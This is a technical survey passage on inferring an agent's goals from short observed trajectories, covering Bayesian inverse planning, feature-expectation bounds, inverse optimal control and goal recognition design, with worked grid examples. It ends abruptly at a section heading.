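# Recognising an agent's goals from short observed trajectories

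## What an observer tries to infer from a few steps

Goal recognition is working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. The agent and the observer may each be a person, a robot or a program. A kitchen robot has to guess which dish the cook is making while it can still help, and a guard wants to know where a stranger is heading before the stranger gets there. So the observer often has to work from a short trajectory that ends well before the goal and contains only a few states and the actions the agent took in them.

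Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, define the problem with four inputs. The observer has a model of the world (the starting state, the available actions and their effects), a list of candidate goals, a prior probability for each candidate, and a sequence of observed actions. From these, the observer computes a new probability for each goal. Other definitions require less. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, seek only the goal that makes the observations most likely. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, accept any set of candidates for which some plan fits the observations. Their definition also assumes that the true goal is on the list, which matters a good deal later. When actions arrive one at a time, *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid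 Online Goal Recognition* (2023) treats the task as a series of recognition problems, each with one more action than the last.

Research on goal recognition began separately in artificial intelligence and cognitive science. In 1986 Henry Kautz and James Allen published a logical theory of plan recognition, and early systems matched observed actions against a library of known plans. Eugene Charniak and Robert Goldman added probabilities in the early 1990s. Someone still had to write the library, until Ramírez and Geffner replaced it with a planning program that works out how an agent would pursue each goal. Cognitive scientists reached a similar idea by studying how people interpret one another's behaviour. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007) and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gave a mathematical form to the philosopher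 Daniel Dennett's principle of rationality, which says that we expect agents to do what serves their desires given their beliefs. Inverse planning uses that expectation to infer an agent's desires from its actions. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) groups both lines of research as Bayesian accounts of the same problem.

### Goals, reward functions and behaviour groups

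Work on this subject often confuses three things an observer might try to infer. A goal, in the basic sense that Baker and colleagues use, is a particular state of the world that the agent means to bring about, such as standing on a certain square. A reward function is more general. It assigns a number to every state or action, so it can also describe an agent that likes shade along the way, or one that has no end state to reach and just prefers some places to others. A behaviour group is a set of agents that act alike, whatever they want.

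Two people with the same goal can easily behave differently, for example by walking to the same shop along different streets. People with different goals can also behave alike for a while. If two people leave the same house for different shops and share a street for the first ten minutes, an observer can't tell from their behaviour during that time that their goals differ.

Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, studied a combat game in which everyone knows that both sides want to win. One side wants to know whether the other means to assault, flank or fall back. Rucker and colleagues represent that strategy by a reward function, because a reward function can still apply after a change of scene that makes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) useless. For example, an agent wants to reach a square to its right, and an observer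 has recorded only "it goes right". If a wall then blocks the way, the recorded rule fails, while "it wants that square" still predicts a detour. Representing strategies this way causes some confusion of terms, because a method that identifies strategies well in this sense has not yet been shown to identify goals.

Sometimes an observer only needs to know which group an agent belongs to. Qiao and Beling (2013), in *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model*, give the example of high-frequency trading, where an observer is unlikely to learn a trading program's exact strategy but would still like to know what type of program it is. They infer a reward function for each agent and group the agents by these functions, even when the agents do not maximise any reward. This can work with inferred functions that are quite wrong, as long as the errors differ between groups.

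### A model of how the agent chooses

To infer goals from actions, the observer needs a model of how goals produce actions. The usual one is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward $R(s)$ for each state, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward five steps away is multiplied by 0.77 and a reward ten steps away by 0.60.

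A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the total discounted reward an agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The action value does the same for a single choice:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

In words, it is the reward here plus the discounted value of wherever the action is likely to lead.

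A perfectly rational agent always takes an action with the highest $Q$. Real agents slip, and an observer who allows for no slips will sooner or later meet behaviour that no goal explains. Most models therefore assume noisily rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

The agent is more likely to choose better actions but can still choose worse ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) credits this rule to Luce's 1959 work. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the agent chooses better actions. In *Human irrationality* (2021), $\beta = 0$ gives uniformly random choices and a very large $\beta$ gives nearly perfect ones. According to Baker and colleagues, the observer faces a trade-off, because a high $\beta$ fits a direct path very well but a wandering one very badly, while a low $\beta$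 fits almost any path passably but none closely. With only three or four steps to go on, the observer's confidence depends heavily on $\beta$.

The rule is convenient, but it captures only some kinds of error. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that it is not the only plausible model of noisy choice; in random-utility models, for instance, an agent picks the best option after random noise is added to the value of each. A more serious limit for goal recognition is that the formula gives two actions with equal $Q$ equal probability at every $\beta$, so no setting of $\beta$ can represent an agent that has two equally good routes and always takes the same one.

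### Bayes' rule on a two-goal grid

With a policy $\pi_G$ for each candidate goal $G$, the observer can update by Bayes' rule. If $O$ is the observed sequence,

$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

When the observer sees every state and action so far, the likelihood $P(O \mid G)$ is the product of the probabilities $\pi_G(a_t \mid s_t)$ of the actions taken. The transition probabilities can be left out because they are the same under every goal.

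In this example, an agent on a grid can move right, left, up or down. It starts at (0,0). Goal A is at (5,0), five squares to the right, and goal B is at (5,5), five right and five up. The agent always takes a shortest path, and when two moves both lie on a shortest path, it picks either with equal probability. Before it moves, A and B are equally likely to be its goal.

An agent heading for A must move right, with probability 1. An agent heading for B can move right or up, with probability 1/2 each. After one step right the probability of A is therefore

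$$\frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac12} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Each further step right halves the likelihood of B. Two steps give A a probability of 4/5, three give 8/9, and $n$ steps give $2^n/(2^n+1)$. A single step up rules out A, since no shortest path to A includes a step up.

The only evidence for A is that the agent kept going right when it could have gone up, so the evidence builds slowly. Even after five steps, when the agent is standing on A, the probability of A is 32/33, still short of 1, because an agent bound for B could have taken the same route. The prior also has a lasting effect. If the observer had initially given A a probability of only 1/10, three steps right would raise it to 8/17, a little under one half.

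The step up is decisive only because the model leaves no room for mistakes. Ramírez and Geffner give an example in which an agent on a larger grid takes a roundabout path to one of six candidate goals. Their 2009 method, which allowed only optimal plans, would have rejected all six. Their 2010 version ranks the goals instead, but it ranks wrong ones highest for some time: three other goals lead until step 3, two others lead after step 7, and the true goal leads alone only after step 11. Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition*, address the same problem by adding up the logarithms of the action probabilities and setting a minimum for each one. An action that looks impossible under some goal then counts heavily against that goal without eliminating it.

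### Four ways to have too little evidence

"Few observations" can mean at least four things, and a method that copes with one may fail at another.

The trajectory may stop early, as it does on the grid, and how much harder this makes it to infer the goal depends on where the routes to the candidate goals divide. In some of the mazes that Baker and colleagues drew, the shortest routes to two goals run together around a wall and separate only at the step after it. That one step is better evidence of which goal the agent is pursuing than the ten steps before it.

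Steps may also be missing from the middle. If the full plan is *a, b, c, d, e*, the observer might see only *a* and *d*. (A sensor can also report an action that never happened; Pereira and colleagues call that noise and define it separately.) *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes an observation that forms the opening of a path from one whose actions merely occur somewhere along it in the right order. On the grid, an observer who knows that the agent's first move was to the right gives A a probability of 2/3, but one who knows only that the agent moves right at some point learns nothing about the goal, because every shortest path to either goal contains five such moves. On the other hand, scattered observations can include steps from late in the journey, which an early cut-off never does. Showing the observer 10% of the actions, drawn from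 the whole plan, is therefore a different test from showing the first 10%.

The number of trajectories is separate from their length. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines a demonstration as one or more trajectories and averages over them, which is common in work on inferring reward functions. Three separate walks on the grid, each cut off after one step to the right, give A the same 8/9 as one walk of three steps, provided the agent has the same goal each time. In the maze with the wall, even a thousand first steps would not distinguish the two goals. Whose trajectories they are also matters. Elhadad and colleagues give their recogniser past demonstrations for each goal, then use it to infer the goal of a new, partial trajectory. The observer there has little evidence about the current goal but may have plenty about how people usually pursue each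 one.

The remaining source of uncertainty is ignorance about the agent itself, which seeing more steps does not necessarily remove. Elhadad and colleagues describe a person who leaves home either for a grocery to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two routes to the grocery take equally long, and this person always takes the one that goes north first, through a park. Suppose the person sets off east. An observer who assumes only that people take efficient routes finds the grocery and the workplace about equally likely, while an observer who knows the habit concludes that the person is going to work.

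The table shows how much the probability of A in the two-goal grid depends on the assumptions about the agent. The steps to the right are the same in every case, and the prior is always even.

| What the observer assumes about the agent | One step right | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses evenly among shortest-path moves | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Chooses evenly among whole shortest paths | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
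| Noisily rational, $\beta = 1$ | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Takes a shortest path, right moves first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Takes a shortest path, up moves first | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second row reflects a choice that Rosa and colleagues point out between spreading probability evenly over complete paths and spreading it evenly over the moves at each junction. Of the 252 shortest paths to B, 126 begin with at least one step right, 56 with at least two and 21 with at least three, so under the complete-path assumption the probability of the observed steps given B falls slightly faster than by halving at each step. The noisy row assumes an open grid, a cost of 1 per move and no discounting, and gives A a probability of 0.18 instead of zero after a first step up. These differences are modest compared with those in the last two rows, where a fixed habit makes the same three steps either no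 evidence at all or proof.

Besides the agent's habits, the observer may not know its beliefs or all its possible goals. The models that Baker and colleagues tested in 2009 assume that the agent sees its whole surroundings, so its beliefs match the facts. But an agent with a false belief may take the most efficient route to the wrong place. The observer's list of candidate goals may also be incomplete. If there is a third goal at (8,0), further along the same row as A, with the same prior as the other two, then after three steps right the probability of A is 8/17 instead of 8/9, and the third goal also has probability 8/17. An observer who had left that goal off the list would be nearly 90% sure of A, and could not detect the mistake from the three steps. Qiao and Beling write that in practice, information about goals is often completely missing.

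Recognition methods differ mainly in where they get their expectations about the agent. Some invert a planner, computing how a more or less rational agent would pursue each candidate goal and comparing the observed steps with that. Others, like that of Elhadad and colleagues, learn a model for each goal from past behaviour, and can pick up a habit like the walk through the park if the examples contain it. The rest summarise behaviour directly, for example by listing the states and actions in order or by averaging features of the states visited (the feature expectation), and compare agents by those summaries without modelling what they want.

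## Mathematical results on short trajectories and feature expectations

Of the ways to summarise behaviour directly, the feature expectation has the clearest mathematical justification. It comes from work on teaching machines by demonstration. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wanted a program to learn tasks such as highway driving from an expert. Good driving involves trade-offs between speed, following distance, lane choice and other factors, which few people could write down as a reward function. They showed that the program doesn't need the true reward function if it can match the expert's feature expectation, a kind of average of the features of the expert's states.

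### Why the feature expectation fixes a policy's value

Each state has a list of $k$ features, $\phi(s)$, which are numbers between 0 and 1. In driving, one feature might be 1 when the car is in the right-hand lane and 0 otherwise. Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w$. The feature expectation of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy produces on average:

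$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and the value of the policy is

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

Two policies with the same feature expectation therefore earn the same total reward, whatever the weights are. If the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, and two policies' feature expectations are within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other, their total rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$.

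Any reward function can be written in this linear form by using a separate feature for every pair of state and action, although $k$ then becomes very large. If the true reward is only approximately linear in the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest approximation error.

### The projection method

The argument above runs from the feature expectation to the value. An observer who wants to know the agent's goal would like to go from the feature expectation to the weights, and that doesn't follow. The simpler of Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms, the projection method, shows why. It takes the expert's feature expectation $\mu_E$ and looks for a policy that matches it:

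1. Pick any policy, compute its feature expectation and call that point $\bar\mu$.
2. Set $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$. If $w$ is shorter than the tolerance $\epsilon$, stop.
3. Find the optimal policy for the reward $w \cdot \phi(s)$ and compute its feature expectation.
4. Draw a line from $\bar\mu$ to this new point, move $\bar\mu$ to the place on the line nearest to $\mu_E$, and return to step 2.

The point $\bar\mu$ is always a weighted average of the feature expectations of policies already found. A program can achieve this average by picking one of those policies at random before it starts, with the weights as probabilities.

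For example, suppose an agent decides at every step, including the first, whether to stand in the shade, beside a shop, or somewhere with neither. With $\gamma = 0.95$, an agent that always stands in the shade scores 20 on the shade feature, because $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = 20$. The expert scores 12 for shade and 8 for the shop. If the method starts from a policy that scores zero on both, its first four weight vectors are (12, 8), (0, 8), (3.5, 2.1) and (1.6, 3.1), and the remaining distance to the expert's scores falls from 14.4 to 8.0, 4.1 and 3.5. The expert may like the two places equally, in which case any division of its time between them is optimal, but none of the four vectors has equal weights. The method gets closer to the expert's behaviour at each step, while its estimates of what the expert wants vary widely.

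Abbeel and Ng state that their guarantee depends only on matching feature expectations and that the algorithm need not recover the true reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the learned "reward function" as a classifier that separates the expert from every strategy found so far, and I think that is the right way to see it. Even exact feature expectations would leave the reward uncertain, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) call this the identification problem in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

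### How many demonstrations the theorem requires

In practice, the program can only estimate $\mu_E$, by averaging over $m$ observed trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng prove how large $m$ has to be. Their proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded random quantities is likely to stray from its true mean. Each component of the feature expectation lies between 0 and 1 when multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so the chance that the estimate of one scaled component is off by more than $\tau$ is at most $2e^{-2\tau^2 m}$. Summing over all $k$ features bounds the chance of such an error in any of them by $2k e^{-2\tau^2 m}$.

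They then choose $\tau = (1-\gamma)\epsilon / (2\sqrt{k})$, which keeps the whole estimate within $\epsilon/2$ of the truth. The projection method needs to bring its own policy within $\epsilon/2$ of the estimate, so the two distances add up to at most $\epsilon$. Setting the chance of failure to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the theorem: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's value falls short of the expert's by no more than $\epsilon$ if

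$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

This bound is conservative. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features and $\gamma = 0.99$. The formula requires about 100,000 trajectories to guarantee, with 95% confidence, a value within a tenth of the largest possible one, but in their experiment a few trajectories were enough to come close to the expert's performance.

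The theorem concerns the number of trajectories and assumes that each one is long enough. The sum in the definition has infinitely many terms, and Abbeel and Ng explain in a footnote that they cut it off after $\log_\gamma(\epsilon(1-\gamma))$ steps, which adds an error of at most $\epsilon$. For the same grid and tolerance, that is about 230 steps. An observer with a short trajectory can't choose the cut-off, so the truncation error becomes the main problem.

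### Two errors, and only one shrinks with more trajectories

Suppose the observer has $m$ trajectories of $H$ steps each, counting the starting state as the first. Write $\mu_i^H$ for the true average of feature $i$ over those $H$ steps, and $\hat\mu_i$ for the observer's estimate. The total error splits into two parts:

$$\hat\mu_i - \mu_i = (\hat\mu_i - \mu_i^H) + (\mu_i^H - \mu_i)$$

The first bracket is sampling error. A trajectory's discounted total over $H$ steps lies between 0 and $(1-\gamma^H)/(1-\gamma)$, so by Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every feature's sampling error is at most

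$$\frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Four times as many trajectories halve this bound. The second bracket is truncation error, the part of the sum that comes after the observer stops watching. Each feature is at most 1, so the missing part is at most

$$\gamma^H + \gamma^{H+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

This expression does not depend on $m$, the number of trajectories. Without a model that connects the first six steps to the seventh, an observer can learn no more about the seventh step from a million six-step trajectories than from one.

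With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $H = 6$, the observer sees $1 - 0.95^6$, or 26.5%, of the discounted weight. For 100 features and 200 trajectories, at 95% confidence, the sampling bound is about 0.76 and the truncation bound is 14.7, on a scale where the largest possible score is 20. Raising the number of trajectories to 20,000 would cut the sampling bound to 0.08 but would not change the truncation bound. The observer would need about 45 steps to see 90% of the weight. The table gives the same calculation for other discount factors and lengths.

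| Discount factor | Steps watched | Weight seen | Truncation bound | Sampling bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6 | 5.9% | 94.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 6 | 26.5% | 14.7 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 64.2% | 7.2 | 1.85 |
| 0.95 | 45 | 90.1% | 2.0 | 2.59 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 73.8% | 1.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 98.4% | 0.03 | 0.28 |

The sampling bound rises with the number of steps because a total over more steps can vary more. At 45 steps the two bounds are about equal, and collecting more trajectories starts to be worthwhile.

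The truncation bound is a worst case, but realistic features can come close to it. A feature reaches the bound if it is 0 throughout the observed steps and 1 ever after. The feature "is standing at the goal" behaves almost exactly like that when an agent walks to a distant goal and stays there. If the goal is ten steps away and $\gamma = 0.95$, this feature's true expectation is about 12, but the six-step estimate is 0. Truncation therefore causes the largest error in the feature that would be most useful for recognising the goal.

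Some definitions of feature expectations cover a finite number of steps, so they have no infinite tail. In *Approximate MaxEnt Inverse Optimal Control and Its Application for Mental Simulation*, Huang, Farahmand and colleagues sum features without discounting over a fixed number of steps $T$, and every demonstration runs for all $T$ steps. The part of their error bound that comes from having few demonstrations shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows. A finite horizon only helps if the observer watches to the end, because a demonstration that stops at step 6 of 50 still omits the features from the last 44 steps.

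### When a poor estimate can still identify the goal

All this concerns how accurately the observer can estimate $\mu$, but recognising a goal requires less. An observer who already has examples of agents heading for A and for B can summarise the first six steps of each group, do the same for a new agent, and see which group's summary is closer. Every trajectory is cut off at the same step, so the cut-off doesn't prevent recognition as long as the two groups' six-step summaries differ. If they differ by $\Delta$ on some feature, the observer can divide the groups at the midpoint and will classify the agent correctly whenever the sampling error is below $\Delta/2$.

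The two-goal grid shows how far apart accuracy and recognition can be. Suppose that agents stay at their goals once they arrive, and that the only feature is the agent's row divided by five, which is 0 at A and 1 at B. With $\gamma = 0.95$ the full feature expectation is 0 for an agent bound for A and 15.2 for one bound for B. The six-step averages are 0 and 1.25. As an estimate of the full value, 1.25 is 92% too low. It still separates the groups, and by Hoeffding's inequality the average of 24 short trajectories is enough to classify a B-bound agent correctly at least 95% of the time. (The real number is much smaller, because a single step up already rules out A.)

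If the feature is instead "is standing on B", the six-step average is 0 for both groups, so no number of trajectories will distinguish them. The features have to measure progress towards the goal, not just arrival, unless the agent arrives during the observation. Agents bound for A do arrive in time, on the sixth state, so "is standing on A" averages 0.77 for them and 0.02 for the B-bound agents, some of whom pass through A.

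The possible difference between the two groups' summaries also depends on when their paths diverge. If their features have the same averages for the first $d$ states, the six-step summaries can differ by at most $(\gamma^d - \gamma^6)/(1-\gamma)$ on any feature. For $\gamma = 0.95$, this limit is 4.3 when the groups share only the starting state ($d = 1$), 1.6 when they share the first four states, and 0 when they share all six. In the last case, as when two people leave the same house and walk down the same street, no choice of features can distinguish the groups, because the features depend only on the states.

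The remaining condition is steep discounting. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first six steps carry 98.4% of the weight, so the short summary is nearly the full one. But $w \cdot \mu$ gives the agent's value only if $\gamma$ is the agent's own discount factor. An observer who picks 0.5 for convenience accurately estimates a quantity that the agent may not care about. If the agent does discount at 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, so almost everything the agent is pursuing will show up in its first few steps.

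The same reasoning applies to action features, which describe an agent directly by its observed states and actions. The full ordered list of states and actions includes all the information in a feature expectation computed from the same steps, so in principle it can separate the groups at least as well. But the list has many more entries, so an observer with few examples may overfit to them.

Two summaries may also differ for reasons unrelated to goals. Agents with the same goal can have different habits, like the walker who goes through the park. They can also start in different places, which is a serious problem when trajectories are short. In six states an agent on a grid moves at most five squares, so if the starting points are scattered over a large grid, position features mostly reflect where each agent began. Experiments described later, with simulated grid agents watched for exactly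 six steps, show how much this matters. A summary can stand in for a goal only if summaries differ more between goals than among agents with the same goal.

The conditions hold in Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment. One of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. In one style he kept to the right lane but went off the road to avoid other cars, and in another he drove off the road and came back to hit them. The first style scored 0.71 for the right lane and 0.29 for off-road on the right, and the second scored 0.29 and 0.71. The learned policies' scores differed from these by up to about 0.04, far too little to confuse the styles. Driving style is visible throughout a drive and the features were chosen to capture it, so a recording didn't have to reach any particular end.

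### Solving for the unseen future

A truncated feature expectation treats everything after the last observation as zero. Another approach is to treat the future as an unknown and solve for it together with the weights. *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2021) does this for agents that move smoothly, such as robot arms. Inverse optimal control is control engineers' name for inverse reinforcement learning, with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise.

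The agent's state $x_t$ has $n$ components, and its action $u_t$ has $p$ components, such as the torques on $p$ joints. The observer knows the dynamics, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$, and assumes that the agent minimises the sum of $w \cdot \phi(x_t, u_t)$ over the whole trajectory. If it does, no small change to any action can lower the total cost. This gives two equations at each step:

$$\lambda_t = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} w + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1}, \qquad 0 = \left(\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial u_t}\right)^{\!\top} w + \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_t}\right)^{\!\top} \lambda_{t+1}$$

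The vector $\lambda_t$, called the costate, measures how much the remaining cost would change if the state at time $t$ were slightly different. Both equations are linear in the weights and the costates. The observer can therefore eliminate the costates inside the observed segment and keep only one, just after its end, which carries all the influence of the unseen future. What remains is a single linear system, in which the recovery matrix $\mathbf{K}$ depends only on the observed segment and the chosen features:

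$$\mathbf{K}\begin{bmatrix} w \\ \lambda \end{bmatrix} = 0$$

There are $k + n$ unknowns. The true weights solve the system, so the rank of $\mathbf{K}$ (the number of independent equations in it) cannot exceed $k + n - 1$. When the rank reaches that number, all solutions are multiples of one another, and the observer knows the weights up to a common scale. When it is lower, some other set of weights fits the segment equally well. Each observed step adds $p$ equations, so the observer needs at least $(k + n - 1)/p$ steps, rounded up. The minimal observation length is the first length at which the rank reaches $k + n - 1$, which an observer can check as the steps arrive.

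A small example shows how this can reveal a goal. An agent on a line pays a cost of $q(x-g)^2 + ru^2$ at every step, where $g$ is its target, $u$ is how far it moves, and $q$ and $r$ are weights on distance and effort. The two equations above combine into

$$r(u_t - u_{t-1}) = q(x_t - g)$$

Suppose the agent starts at 2, moves 4 to reach 6, moves 2 to reach 8, and then moves 1. Its movement changes by $-2$ at position 6 and by $-1$ at position 8. Only the target $g = 10$, with $q/r = 0.5$, fits both changes, so the target can be identified from three moves, before the agent reaches it. Three is also the minimum given by the formula, since the cost has three features ($x^2$, $x$ and $u^2$) and the state and action have one component each.

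The observer infers the target from how the agent slows down. An agent that moved one square at every step would provide no evidence, because every change in its movement would be zero. The calculation is also sensitive to small errors. If the observer misreads the second move as 2.2, with everything else correct, the inferred target changes from 10 to 12.

Jin and colleagues tested the method on a two-component linear system with a 50-step trajectory. It recovered the weights exactly from four steps, the theoretical minimum for that system. An existing method that ignores the unseen future needed about 30 steps when observation began at the start of the trajectory, and all the remaining steps when it began at step 2 or step 40. Four steps is a favourable result, since an earlier version of the work, *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (2018), reports needing about 20 steps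 for the same dynamics with different weights and a longer horizon.

Noise greatly increases the length of trajectory needed. With noisy data the equations never agree perfectly, so the rank condition can't hold exactly, and the program instead checks whether one solution fits much better than any independent alternative. On a simulated two-joint arm with a 100-step movement, the average length needed was 8% of the trajectory with very slight noise (a standard deviation of 0.00001), 34% at 0.01 and 70% at 0.1. The average error in the weights stayed below 1%, although these averages include only the runs that succeeded. Adding features that play no part in the agent's cost also increases the length needed. For the arm at a noise level of 0.001, it rose from 12% of the trajectory with the three correct features to 46% with nine irrelevant ones added. If two candidate features are multiples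 of each other, the rank condition can't hold for a trajectory of any length.

The arm experiment also shows that a reward function need not include the agent's goal. The arm's cost had only torque terms, and its destination was a separate constraint on the final state. The recovered weights therefore describe how the arm divides effort between its joints, and would be the same if it were reaching somewhere else. In the example on the line, the target could be recovered because it was part of the cost.

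The recovery matrix avoids the truncation bound by assuming much more. The observer must know the dynamics, the candidate features must include the true ones, the agent must behave optimally, and the recording must have little noise. A feature expectation can be averaged from any behaviour, optimal or not. The result that four steps can be enough doesn't apply to people who take detours or agents that choose among four moves on a grid, because they don't fit the smooth optimal model.

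### How far ahead the observer's model must look

Any method that infers a goal from early steps has to connect those steps with a later reward. That usually requires planning, and planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. In *Between Imitation and Intention Learning*, MacGlashan and Littman model the agent as a planner that looks only $h$ steps ahead. Their method, receding-horizon inverse reinforcement learning, finds the reward function that makes this planner most likely to act as the expert did. The planner looks $h$ steps ahead again after every move, so its horizon recedes. This $h$ is separate from the number of steps the observer watches, and in their grid experiment the demonstrations ran all the way to the goal.

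At $h = 0$, the reward scores each action in each state, which amounts to imitation. A large enough $h$ gives ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. For values in between, the learned reward has to account for what happens beyond the planner's horizon. With $h = 1$, a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour can have the same shape as the value function of the full task, which rises gradually towards the goal.

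MacGlashan and Littman gave their program four demonstrations on a 30 by 30 grid with one kind of goal square and three kinds of obstacle. They then ran three tests, two from new starting points and one with the goal moved. With $h = 45$, far enough to include the goal, the program reached the goal every time without hitting an obstacle. With $h = 6$ it trained in 1.7 seconds instead of 8 and still reached the goal every time, but it hit two obstacles in the first test and one in each of the others. With $h = 1$ it hit two, three and two obstacles in the three tests. With $h = 0$ it failed all three, and a decision tree that copied the expert's actions failed when the goal moved.

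A little lookahead was clearly useful, but the short-horizon versions also benefited from features that measured the distance to the nearest square of each type. With these features, looking one step ahead was enough to show whether the agent was getting closer. When MacGlashan and Littman plotted the reward learned with $h = 6$, it looked more like the value function than like the reward that had produced the demonstrations. Such a reward is fine for controlling a robot, but an observer who read it as the agent's goal would wrongly conclude that the agent wants to be in all the places it passes through on the way to its goal.

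Without distance features, a short lookahead can make goal recognition fail. In the two-goal grid, A is five steps from the start and B is ten. Each candidate agent is rewarded only for reaching its goal, and it chooses at random among the four moves when that goal is beyond the lookahead. If the observer's model looks four steps ahead, it predicts random moves for both goals, so a step to the right leaves the probability of A at 1/2. If it looks five to nine steps ahead, it predicts that an A-bound agent will go right and a B-bound agent will still move at random, so the same step raises the probability of A to 4/5. With a lookahead of ten or more steps, the model includes both goals and gives the correct answer, 2/3. A lookahead that reaches only the nearer goal therefore biases the observer towards that goal, and the observer could not detect the bias from the steps themselves.

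## Mathematical results on goals that behaviour cannot tell apart

A better recognition method can correct the bias of a short lookahead, but no method can remove two kinds of uncertainty. The agent may not yet have done anything that distinguishes between its possible goals. Two different explanations could also fit everything the agent does, however long it is observed.

### How long an agent can hide its goal

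In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) introduced a measure of how long the first kind of uncertainty can last. They call a sequence of actions non-distinctive if it begins optimal plans for at least two goals. The worst-case distinctiveness of an environment is the length of its longest non-distinctive sequence, so despite the name, a high value is bad for the observer. The definition assumes that agents act optimally, actions have predictable results and the observer sees every action.

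In the two-goal grid, with the start at (0,0), A at (5,0) and B at (5,5), the worst-case distinctiveness is five. Five steps right are a complete shortest path to A and also the first half of a shortest path to B. Two goals can share at most the whole shortest path to the nearer one, which here is five steps, so an optimal agent that takes a sixth step must be going to B.

Five steps is the worst case, and most agents heading for B reveal their goal much sooner. If they are equally likely to step right or up each time, they take 0.97 steps right on average before their first step up, and one in 32 reaches A without going up.

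Listing every shortest path is a slow way to compute the measure, since 252 of them lead to B even on this small grid. Keren and colleagues instead give a planning program two agents that start together, one for each goal. The program minimises the agents' total step count, in which a step counts slightly less if both agents take it together. The best joint plan then keeps the agents together for as long as possible. The reduction per shared step has to be small enough that the total reduction never makes up for the extra steps of a detour. On the grid it must be below 1/5 of a step, because the agents can share at most five steps.

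Sometimes the observer also controls the environment. An airport, for example, can put up barriers so that passengers reveal earlier which gate they are heading for. Keren and colleagues look for the smallest set of forbidden actions that minimises worst-case distinctiveness without lengthening the shortest path to any goal. In their example, a passenger enters a room and can walk four steps forward before turning left or right to a gate. One barrier in front of the entrance reduces the measure from four to zero, because the passenger has to turn at once.

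The two-goal grid needs more than one barrier for the first step to identify the goal. The designer cannot forbid the first step right, because every path to A needs it, so they must remove every shortest path to B that starts with that step. Forbidding upward moves from (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (4,0) and (5,0) does this. A B-bound agent that stepped right would have to come back before going up, so it now goes up first. The shortest paths are still five steps to A and ten to B. Forbidding only the move from (5,0) would lower the measure to four, while forbidding only the move from (1,0) would leave it at five. Keren and colleagues' search therefore tries forbidding only actions that appear in the two plans with the longest shared opening.

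They tested the search on 710 problems from four planning domains, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

| Domain | Search finished | Improvement found | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 95% | 21% | 3.45 steps |
| IPC-Grid+ | 85% | 47% | 3.36 steps |
| Logistics | 86% | 14% | 3.46 steps |
| Block-words | 63% | 9% | 1 step |

Some improvements took very few changes. In one IPC-Grid+ problem, forbidding a single move reduced the measure from four to zero. But in every domain the search found no improvement for more than half the problems, so an observer can't rely on redesign to make goals clear early.

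### Detours and missing sensors

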